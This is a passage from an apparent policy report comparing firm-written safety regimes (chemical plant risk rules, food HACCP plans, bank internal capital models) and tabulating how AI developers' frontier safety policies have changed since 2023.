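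The 2024 rule reduced the firm's freedom to decide when a plant is safe enough. Refineries and chemical manufacturers must examine safer technologies, such as using less of a dangerous substance or replacing it. Some must also assess whether the safer designs are practicable and adopt at least one practicable protective measure, such as a blast wall, or a combination that protects equally well. This further requirement applies to those with a recent accident, a similar plant within a mile, or a refinery process that uses hydrogen fluoride. In the worked example, the firm with the looser criterion could no longer stop just because its calculation gave 0.0001. The rule also requires companies to get an outside audit after an accident and to explain why they decline certain safety recommendations.

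In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw much of this. Existing plants would no longer have to examine or adopt safer technologies, although new processes would still need the initial analysis. EPA proposed two options for outside audits. One would require them only for plants with two accidents in five years, and that requirement would expire after 10 years. The other would end the audit requirement immediately. EPA estimates that the changes would save industry about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly by removing the duty to adopt safer measures. Only about $130,000 a year of savings across the whole industry would come from dropping the written explanations for declined recommendations, which would let outsiders see where a firm had decided that a risk was acceptable.

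EPA infers from the fall in accidents between 2014 and 2023 that many plants already had successful prevention programmes. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) objects that data from before the 2024 measures took effect can't show that the measures are unnecessary. It also notes that 335 accidents in those ten years affected people or property outside the plants. The objection is sound, but the data also can't show that the measures would work.

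New Jersey already requires plants to consider safer technologies, but its record has not shown whether this prevents accidents. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and gave this as a reason to drop its own requirement. In 2022 it reviewed the data again and concluded that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

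EPA told Inside Climate News that it aimed to complete the revision in late 2026, and in late September Earthjustice still described the revision as a proposal. Plants don't have to comply with most of the 2024 requirements until 10 May 2027, so EPA may withdraw them before anyone can observe their effect on accidents.

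## Do firm-written safety plans reduce illness? The record of food plants

Food plants offer a better test of firm-written plans than chemical plants do, because contamination is common enough to measure. A chicken plant can test its carcasses for Salmonella every day, while a chemical plant may go a century without a serious accident. Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate from 1999 that unsafe food caused 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States.

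For most of the twentieth century, federal meat inspectors mainly inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which can't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that inspects meat and poultry, required plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method the food industry had developed decades earlier for NASA.

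### A plan for roast beef

Suppose a plant cooks roast beef. Its staff chart every step of production and ask what could make the meat unsafe. One hazard is Salmonella on the raw beef. Cooking kills it, so they name cooking a critical control point, a step where the plant can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. They then write down a critical limit for that step, such as 145°F at the centre of the meat for at least four minutes.

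Workers measure each batch's temperature and record it at the time. If a batch misses the limit, the plant must find and fix the cause and make sure no unsafe meat leaves. The current regulation, eCFR's *Part 417—Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, also requires the plant to test whether its plan works, review each batch's records before shipping it, and reassess the plan at least once a year.

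The plant chose the cooking time and temperature, but they had to achieve a result set by the government. FSIS's *Requirements for the production of cooked beef, roast beef, and cooked corned* (2021) call for a 6.5-log₁₀ reduction in Salmonella, which means cutting the number of living bacteria by a factor of about 3.2 million. FSIS's *Appendix A and Compliance Guidelines* list combinations that achieve this, including four minutes at 145°F or an instant at 158°F.

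If the bacteria die at a steady rate, each tenfold reduction at 145°F takes 4 ÷ 6.5 minutes, or about 37 seconds. A roast that starts with 1,000 Salmonella cells has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing a survivor after four minutes. If a worker takes the roast out after three minutes, the chance rises to about 1 in 75. The plant's temperature record would show the mistake the same day.

Before HACCP, FSIS told plants step by step how to cook and cool products such as roast beef. Its cooking table is now voluntary, and a plant may rely on other scientific evidence. Plants still have less choice for some products. Food Safety Magazine notes that cooked poultry needs a 7-log reduction, and that makers of uncured meat patties must meet cooking times and temperatures set by regulation.

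| Product | What the government fixes | What the plant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked roast beef | A 6.5-log reduction in Salmonella | Cooking time and temperature |
| Cooked poultry | A 7-log reduction in Salmonella | Cooking time and temperature |
| Cooked uncured meat patties | Minimum cooking times and temperatures | Equipment and monitoring |
| Deli meat | No detectable *Listeria monocytogenes* | One of three approaches to control |
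| Raw poultry | A standard for how often samples contain Salmonella | Control points and their limits |

A critical limit resembles an AI developer's capability threshold because both are proxies for harm that is harder to observe. But a plant must design its critical limits to meet any standard FSIS has set for the result, while the American AI laws set no such standard for developers' thresholds.

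### Contamination and illness since 1996

The Department of Agriculture issued the 1996 rule without knowing how much illness it would prevent. According to Senate testimony in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, the department estimated that the rule would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years and calculated that foodborne illness would have to fall by 14–17% to justify that cost. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, adds that a study done four years later found the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits.

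National illness figures don't show a clear improvement. The rate of confirmed Salmonella infections was about the same in the early 2020s as in the late 1990s, roughly 15 per 100,000 people a year. That rate includes infections from eggs, vegetables and pets, so illness from meat could have fallen even though the overall rate didn't. But the consumer advocate Michael Hansen said around the time of a January 2026 FSIS meeting that infections from poultry had risen steadily over the past decade.

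Contamination has fallen more clearly than illness. In *Survey of U.S. broiler establishments on Campylobacter Performance standards for parts*, Rivera, Thippareddi and colleagues report that chicken companies have reduced Campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, since the government introduced standards for it in 2015. They credit antimicrobial treatments and closer monitoring. The lead author disclosed administrative support from an industry association. PolicyRisk, summarising an FSIS notice, says that the decline in Salmonella contamination in poultry stalled between 2021 and 2024.

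Contamination can fall without a matching fall in illness if the test measures the wrong thing. A standard based on the share of positive samples counts a carcass with a few Salmonella cells the same as one with thousands, and strains that rarely make people sick the same as the most dangerous ones. A plant could therefore halve its positive samples while only slightly reducing the risk of illness.

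Researchers can use juice to separate the effect of HACCP from other causes, because the FDA (2001) imposed it on juice processors when makers of many other foods faced no such rule. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, applied difference-in-differences, the same kind of comparison as in Bennear's study of toxic releases, to records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. In a hypothetical example, if juice illnesses fell by 600 a year and the comparison group's trend implied a fall of 120 anyway, the estimated effect of the rule would be 480 fewer illnesses a year.

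Minor and Parrett estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and concluded that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. The Mercatus Center cites an FDA estimate of recurring costs of $23 million a year. By that estimate, each prevented illness cost roughly $45,000 to $50,000, so the conclusion depends on some of the illnesses being severe.

The Mercatus Center had called the juice rule a failure and argued that pasteurisation was the real solution. These views are compatible because the rule also required a 100,000-fold reduction in the most relevant germ, which producers usually achieve by pasteurisation. The study is therefore good evidence for a firm-written plan combined with a government limit, but it can't isolate the plan's effect.

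Seafood companies had to follow HACCP from the mid-1990s, but the Mercatus Center says illnesses from raw oysters had nearly doubled by 2011. People eat these oysters uncooked, so processors have no step that removes the hazard the way cooking does for roast beef. An AI developer that publishes a model for download has a similar problem, because it can no longer filter dangerous questions or monitor how people use the model.

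### The Salmonella standards and Supreme Beef

In 1996 FSIS also began testing finished raw meat and poultry for Salmonella, to check whether plants' plans worked. It based each product's limit on the national rate of contamination. For raw ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could test positive. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant can't legally sell meat that inspectors haven't approved.

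Frequent test results let a plant correct its plan. Suppose 20% of a plant's chickens carry Salmonella and a new wash cuts the rate to 10%. With about 200 samples before the change and 200 after, the plant would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement statistically. A busy plant could collect those samples in weeks. An AI developer can similarly test how often its filters miss dangerous questions, but it can't measure how often its models contribute to mass-casualty attacks.

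Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, soon challenged the standards in court. It had adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS found Salmonella in 47% of samples in its first series of tests and 20.8% in its second. The company said its own parallel samples from the second series had shown only 7.5%, exactly the passing mark. When the company was about to fail a third time, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued.

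A federal appeals court ruled for the company in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), explaining that the relevant law covered meat made dangerous by "insanitary conditions" during processing. Supreme Beef blamed its results on the beef trimmings it bought, and the department didn't dispute this. FSIS had tested only the finished meat, so it couldn't tell how much contamination came from the plant and how much from the trimmings. Salmonella also didn't make raw meat unfit for sale under the law, because normal cooking kills it.

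The department argued that a high Salmonella rate was a sign of poor controls. Higginbotham replied that it was also a sign of contaminated supplies, which the department had no power to regulate under that law. The current HACCP regulation requires plants to plan for hazards that arise before meat reaches them, yet the court wouldn't let FSIS close the company for failing a test that partly reflected its suppliers' meat.

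After the ruling, FSIS could still act against a plant for violating sanitation or HACCP rules, but not solely for failing the Salmonella standard. It continued testing, and as of June 2026 it was still publishing how individual poultry plants performed, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). Publication can hurt a plant's reputation or drive away customers, but it doesn't take contaminated chicken off the market. A legislature that wanted numerical limits on AI models enforced would need to give the regulator clear authority to enforce them, including when a customer's software contributes to the result.

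### The limit FSIS withdrew

In August 2024, FSIS proposed a limit based on how dangerous the contamination was, which would have addressed the weakness of counting every positive sample equally. The rule would have barred plants from selling covered raw chicken or turkey products that contained both at least 10 colony-forming units (a measure of living bacteria) of Salmonella per gram and a detectable amount of one of the types FSIS considered most dangerous to people.

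The proposal would also have required plants to take paired samples, one early in processing and one after chilling, which would have helped show how much contamination the plant removed. FSIS had also considered a limit for incoming flocks, but it decided that research didn't yet support one, and many small producers and processors said the burden would be overwhelming.

FSIS received 7,089 comments, mostly from organised letter-writing campaigns, and withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. Its Federal Register notice (2025) lists the agency's legal authority, the chosen limits and the cost to small businesses among the most discussed issues. FSIS said it still wanted to reduce illness but needed to reconsider its approach.

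In June 2026 it announced a voluntary pilot instead. A July issue of FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) explains that poultry plants can either measure Salmonella at points throughout their process or add a control point with evidence that it works. In return, they may ask to take some routine samples less often. FSIS will also judge them over a period that is initially 13 weeks long, instead of the usual 52, according to ProFood World.

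A shorter period lets an improving plant drop its old results sooner, but it also makes the results depend more on luck. With one sample a week, a plant with 20% contamination would have about a 5% chance of getting no positives in 13 weeks, and almost no chance over a full year. The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, complained of the agency's announcement: "This one measures. It does not decide." The data may help plants improve their own plans, but for now FSIS has no new limit to hold them to.

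### The Boar's Head outbreak

The Mercatus Center testimony also argued, without giving figures, that most safety failures in food plants now come from poor cleaning, sanitation or management. A 2024 outbreak fits that description. Liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, carried *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) counts 61 people infected in 19 states, of whom 60 went to hospital and 10 died.

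Cooking kills Listeria, but the bacteria can reach the meat afterwards from equipment, floors or dripping water. FSIS lets each plant choose whether to treat the product after cooking and add something that slows the growth of Listeria, do just one of these, or rely on sanitation alone. The Jarratt plant relied on sanitation alone, so dirty conditions undermined its only defence against contamination after cooking.

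Inspectors had recorded those conditions repeatedly. In autumn 2022, they found food residue on the floor of the liverwurst room and live beetles in a hallway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules dozens* reported that they logged 69 violations in the year before the plant stopped production. One government note called the plant an "imminent threat" before the outbreak, according to Meat+Poultry.

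The plant had to restore sanitary conditions after each recorded violation, and then production continued. In its review, FSIS said inspectors should also consider whether repeated violations point to a wider failure, and promised to train them better to recognise such patterns. The Supreme Beef ruling still let FSIS act on insanitary conditions inside a plant. FSIS suspended operations at the plant only in July 2024, after a contaminated package in a Maryland shop helped link the liverwurst to the outbreak.

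Government testing had also missed the problem. FSIS sampled the plant's products every month, its highest routine frequency. If 1% of packages were contaminated, 12 samples a year would have only an 11% chance of including a contaminated one. During the outbreak, FSIS took 81 samples over two days and found *Listeria monocytogenes* in only one, from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. All 20 product samples were negative. A plant can learn little about its safety plan from a limit of zero when tests so rarely detect a dangerous failure.

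Boar's Head recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant in September 2024. By January 2025 the Justice Department was investigating whether to bring criminal charges, according to Fortune (2025). Particle News later reported that the plant had clearance to reopen, although inspectors had found meat residue and blocked drains at Boar's Head plants in three states during the first half of 2025.

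FSIS responded with weekly checks for warning signs such as condensation, roof leaks and cracked floors. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reported in October 2026 that FSIS would test more widely where shops slice the meat. FSIS laboratories now also look for all Listeria species, including harmless ones. The harmless species thrive in the same conditions as the dangerous one, so finding them can reveal failed cleaning at a plant before anyone falls ill.

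## Do firms measure their own risk honestly? The record of bank capital models

Since 2007, many of the world's largest banks have used their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital the rules require them to hold. Supervisors cannot measure this risk directly, because nobody can observe the chance that a borrower will default next year. Regulators still set the standard that banks must meet, whereas AI developers control both the standard and the measurement. The banks' record therefore helps to show how much a firm can gain from controlling the measurement alone.

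A bank's capital is the money it raises from shareholders or keeps from past profits, rather than borrows. If a bank funds €8 million of a €100 million loan with capital, it can lose €8 million before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Governments require a minimum amount of capital because deposit insurance and bailouts shift part of the cost of a failure onto the public. A bank that expects a rescue resembles Shavell's judgment-proof firm, and without a minimum it would hold too little capital.

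### The Basel bargain

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the major economies, agrees on minimum rules that its members put into national law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups with fixed risk weights. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, and banks had to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, so a €100 million corporate loan required €8 million of capital whoever the borrower was. Riskier companies pay higher interest, so banks could earn more by lending to them without holding more capital.

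The second accord, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, tied the capital requirement to the risk of each loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that a bank could keep roughly the old fixed weights or apply to use its own models. Under the second option, the committee wrote the formula and the bank supplied some or all of four inputs: the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount owed at default and the time left to repay. In the simpler version, the bank estimated only the probability of default.

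Supervisors had to approve each model first, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. The rules were also meant to give banks a small discount to cover the cost of building the models. Coglianese and Lazer's case for firm-written plans applies here too, since borrowers vary widely and a bank knows its own borrowers best.

### A €100 million loan

The Basel Committee's formula estimates losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. For each euro lent to a company, the required capital is

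*K* = *L* × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*R* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *p*] × *m*,

where *p* is the reported probability of default, *L* is the share lost in a default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *R* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and *m* adjusts for the length of the loan. The committee fixed the rules for calculating *R* and *m*.

Suppose the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and the loan has 2.5 years left, the maturity that the Basel Committee (2019) assumes in its table of illustrative risk weights. The capital requirement depends on the reported probability of default as follows.

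| Step | Bank reports 1% | Bank reports 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of similar loans that default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, minus the defaults expected in an average year | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Loss, at 45% of each defaulted loan | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Loss after the adjustment for maturity | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Capital required for €100 million | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
| Equivalent risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

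Reporting a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% cuts the capital the bank must hold by €1.82 million, or about a quarter. If the loan earns €1 million a year, the return on that capital rises from 13.5% to 18%, although the borrower is no less risky.

The proportional saving in capital is larger for safer borrowers. Halving the estimated probability of default from 0.1% to 0.05% cuts the capital requirement by a third. These borrowers also default least often, so their estimates are the hardest to check.

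### Checking a forecast of daily losses

Banks' estimates of trading risk are easier to check. Since the late 1990s, the Basel rules have let banks use their own models to calculate value at risk, the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. At the 99% level, losses should exceed this figure on 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors count these exceptions in a procedure called backtesting. Under the original rules, the bank multiplied its average value at risk by a number that rose with the count.

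| Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

The committee has since changed the main measure of loss and lowered the multipliers, but banks still have to count exceptions, the days when their losses exceed the model's estimate. This test can catch a poor model within a year. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more in a year by bad luck. The chance is 56% for a model that averages exceptions on 2% of days, and 87% for one that averages them on 3% of days.

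The multiplier alone is too small to deter cheating. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution and a bank reports half its true value at risk. It will have about 31 exceptions a year and receive the highest multiplier, which is four. Its capital requirement will then be twice its true value at risk, compared with three times for an honest bank, so cheating still cuts its requirement by a third. The rule therefore relies on the supervisor to investigate a model with ten or more exceptions and, if necessary, stop the bank from using it.

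*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its own risk estimates substantially more often in the next quarter. The pattern was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system, when supervisors most needed accurate estimates. Some of this could be innocent, because turbulent markets can reduce a bank's capital and make its model outdated at the same time. But the Basel rules also create a jump in the expected benefit of underreporting, and the researchers' analysis of that jump also pointed to deliberate underreporting.

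Backtesting can't check the extreme losses in the credit formula. The formula estimates a loss that should be exceeded once in a thousand years, so a supervisor would have to wait 2,500 years to expect 2.5 exceptions. Default probabilities are easier to test because a bank has many borrowers, but the safest borrowers default too rarely for this to help much. If 100 companies each have a default probability of 0.05% a year, as the bank reports, and their defaults are independent, the bank has a 61% chance of seeing no default in a decade. If the true probability is twice as high, the chance is still 37%. Real defaults also cluster in recessions, so a thousand loans in one calm year provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

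### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues tested the default estimates using 2008 to 2012 data on business loans of at least €1.5 million from Germany's credit register, which covers every bank. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank's capital requirement might therefore depend on its own estimates for some loans and on fixed weights for others. The bank reported default probabilities for both groups.

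| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average reported probability of default | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Fixed weight, so the estimate had no effect on capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

On loans where their estimates affected capital requirements, banks underpredicted defaults by 0.83 percentage points on average. The gap was about 1.5 points in 2008 and 0.3 in 2010. On loans with fixed risk weights, where their estimates did not affect capital requirements, the same banks predicted defaults almost exactly in 2008 and overpredicted them in later years. Without that comparison, the 2008 gap would be weak evidence of dishonesty, because a financial crisis makes almost any forecast based on calmer years too low.

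The researchers then compared estimates for the same company in the same year. One bank might have moved its loan to the model-based approach while another was still waiting for approval. Both had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year. Banks reported probabilities 22–29% lower when the estimate affected their capital. For a typical loan, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by about 12.5–17.5%.

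Underreporting was proportionally worst among the loans that looked safest. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital required per €100, from reported probabilities | Capital required per €100, from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
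| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest mistakes would produce part of this pattern. When researchers sort loans by estimated risk, accidental underestimates collect in the lowest group and accidental overestimates in the highest. But honest mistakes should roughly cancel out across all the loans, so the highest group should have fewer defaults than the banks estimated, whereas here it had more.

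If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The group with the lowest reported default probabilities accounted for about €24.4 billion of that. Sorting by reported probability probably inflates these totals somewhat, and the crisis years inflate them further, so the comparison between banks lending to the same company is better evidence of underreporting than the totals are.

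Lower requirements also changed who made loans. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Only large banks could afford to build the models, so a rule meant to make the financial system safer helped the biggest banks grow. Some borrowers presumably benefited, and Behn and colleagues don't try to judge whether this benefit was worth the reduced protection against losses.

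### Honest disagreement and deliberate underreporting

Banks can reasonably defend low risk estimates. They may have safer customers, and two careful analysts with different data can reach different estimates for the same borrower. The Basel Committee's 2013 *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in their assets. The committee also had 32 large banks assess the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Those disagreements could move a bank's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points away from a 10% benchmark, although for most banks the effect was less than 1 point.

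Variation alone therefore can't prove dishonesty. Researchers have to check whether errors are more common when they save the bank money, because honest errors should be no more common in those cases.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates within American loan syndicates, in which several banks lend jointly to one company and each reports its own estimate of the company's risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than their partners. Across a portfolio, their estimates of default probability were lower by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to raise the typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates.

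In Germany too, weakly capitalised banks reported lower default probabilities than stronger banks did for the same company in the same year. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower probabilities. Among the 45 banks, however, larger ones underreported less than smaller ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the most powerful banks cheat most.

Banks seem to have charged borrowers for risk that their reports left out. Behn and colleagues estimated interest rates from companies' accounts and found an average of 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on the others. Lenders normally charge more when they expect more defaults. The researchers could estimate rates for only a small part of the sample, but the difference remained when they compared loans to the same company in the same year. Supervisors couldn't have made this comparison because they didn't have the interest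 rates. An outsider could look for a similar mismatch between what an AI developer tells customers about a model's abilities and what it writes in a safety determination.

Timing helps explain how the estimates became too low. Under the new approach, banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform underpredicted defaults by more than their estimates for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans with fixed weights showed no such difference. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to the new approach. A supervisor would probably have noticed such a drop.

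The approved models distinguished defaulting from non-defaulting borrowers better than the models still waiting for approval. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one. Some inputs are also matters of judgement, such as the quality of a company's managers, and a loan officer who leaves out bad news about a new borrower lowers the risk estimate without changing the model.

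A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If five banks assess a company honestly, the most optimistic one will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan. The register then records only the winner's estimate of the risk, which is probably too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think the higher interest rates show that banks knew about the risk. They don't allege fraud. For the purpose of the rule, the motive matters less than the result, because an innocent underestimate leaves a bank as short of capital as a deliberate one.

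Some evidence counts against another defence, that regulators were too rigid. Banks had to keep using their approved models, and supervisors could object if staff overrode the results too often, so the reported figures might have lagged behind what the banks knew. If rigidity were the cause, banks with more freedom should have done better, but those that estimated all four inputs had lower risk weights and higher losses than those that estimated only the probability of default. The researchers didn't have enough data to confirm this difference with their stricter methods.

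### JPMorgan's model change in 2012

Statistical studies can show that banks' risk estimates lean in a convenient direction, but they seldom show a bank changing an estimate. The "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, showed a bank doing so. Traders in the London branch of its Chief Investment Office had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The size of these positions earned one of the traders the nickname.

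In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million. The bank raised the limit temporarily and then introduced a new model. According to the US Senate investigations subcommittee's report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the old model put the office's value-at-risk at $132 million in late January and the new one put it at $66 million, so the office was back under its original limit without selling anything. Over the first quarter, the face value of its credit derivatives portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

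The change had a plausible technical justification, because staff believed the old model overstated the risk. But the new model ran on spreadsheets with data copied in by hand, and its developer had never built a value-at-risk model. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. The trading unit had pressed JPMorgan's reviewers to finish quickly, and they had approved the model after limited testing.

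On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, several times either model's January figure. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

Backtesting gave little protection. It counts exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's forecast, and that count means little until a new model has months of results. The count also depends on accurate daily losses, so a unit that controls both the forecast and the recorded losses can make a bad forecast look accurate. JPMorgan's traders had been valuing their positions too favourably, and the bank later reduced its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax to correct this.

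JPMorgan paid about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators, much less than it had lost on the trades. It bore the whole loss and could afford it, so it already had the incentive that strict liability is meant to create. But that incentive applied to the company, while the staff who wanted the new model had to get under a limit and had positions to protect. The bank had also set that limit itself, so the episode is closer to the AI case than the Basel formula is.

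### The 72.5% floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could gain from their own models. It set minimum values for some inputs and removed the advanced approach for loans to large companies. The European Central Bank separately began a large review of banks' models that year. The committee's most general measure was the output floor. Once it applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets are

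max(*M*, 72.5% × *S*),

where *M* is the total from the bank's approved models and *S* is the total under the standard approach, which uses fixed rules for everything. Models can therefore reduce a bank's requirement by at most 27.5%.

The committee also lowered the assumed loss in a default on many corporate loans to 40%, the figure that appears in *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach*, part of the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA). With that figure, the bank must hold €6.56 million of capital against the €100 million loan if it reports a 1% probability of default, and €4.95 million if it reports 0.5%. If all the bank's loans are like this one and carry a standard weight of 100%, the floor is 72.5% of €8 million, or €5.8 million. The floor reduces the saving from reporting 0.5% instead of 1% from €1.61 million to €0.76 million, and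 reporting anything below about 0.7% saves nothing more.

The floor works without anyone proving that an estimate is dishonest, but it treats a truthful estimate of 0.2% the same as a false one. A bank with very safe customers has to hold more capital than its real risk justifies, and once the floor binds, it has a reason to seek riskier borrowers, as banks had under the 1988 accord. Regulators accept some loss of accuracy in return for a limit that the bank can't lower by changing its models.

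The United States is moving away from internal models for credit risk altogether. Its largest banks currently calculate their requirements with both models and fixed rules, and must meet the stricter result. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed a single method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would end the current approaches based on internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that the new proposal drops the 72.5% floor included in a 2023 proposal.

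For credit risk, the floor would matter little because banks would no longer supply the estimates. But they could still use their own models, with no floor, for trading risk, the kind involved in the JPMorgan case. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* warns that other countries may relax their own rules in response. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

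Britain's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a floor that rises to 72.5% by 2030. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reported in November that the rules would raise risk-weighted assets at Barclays, while Lloyds expected to benefit.

The European Union has applied a floor since January 2025. It began at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Few European companies have credit ratings, so until the end of 2032 the EU lets a bank use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company when it calculates the floor, provided that the bank's own model puts the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less.

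The concession makes the floor depend on the estimate it was meant to limit. In the example, a bank that reports 0.5% reduces its floor from €5.8 million to €3.77 million. Its modelled requirement of €4.95 million then applies, and it keeps the full €1.61 million saving from reporting 0.5% instead of 1%. The EU is now considering changes to the floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compared the options and found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033.

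## How AI developers' written thresholds have changed since 2023

Unlike banks, AI developers can change the risk limits that apply to them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done so. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. On 2 December 2026, its policy page listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

The table sorts the main changes by direction. A change is looser if the company may now do something it had previously ruled out, or if a safeguard now applies later or covers fewer attackers, and stricter if the reverse is true. Some changes only clarify ambiguous wording, and others add or drop a type of danger.

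| Date | Document | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Six months between rounds of testing instead of three | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter, wider scope |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | A recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Clearer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | Wider scope |
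| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger | Narrower scope |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Freedom to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a model without them | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | No protection required against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Wider scope |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No commitment to pause; strongest security only a recommendation to the industry | Looser |
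| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some unreleased models | Stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clearer |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | A trust outside management may demand external review | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Mixed |
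| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI-research threshold not met unless overall progress speeds up | Looser |
| September 2026 | Google | Early-warning levels and stronger security | Stricter |

Adding up the rows would be misleading because the end of Anthropic's pause commitment matters more than several of the other changes combined. Since 2025, Anthropic has mostly loosened its rules about what it must do, while adopting stricter ones about what it must publish.

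### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

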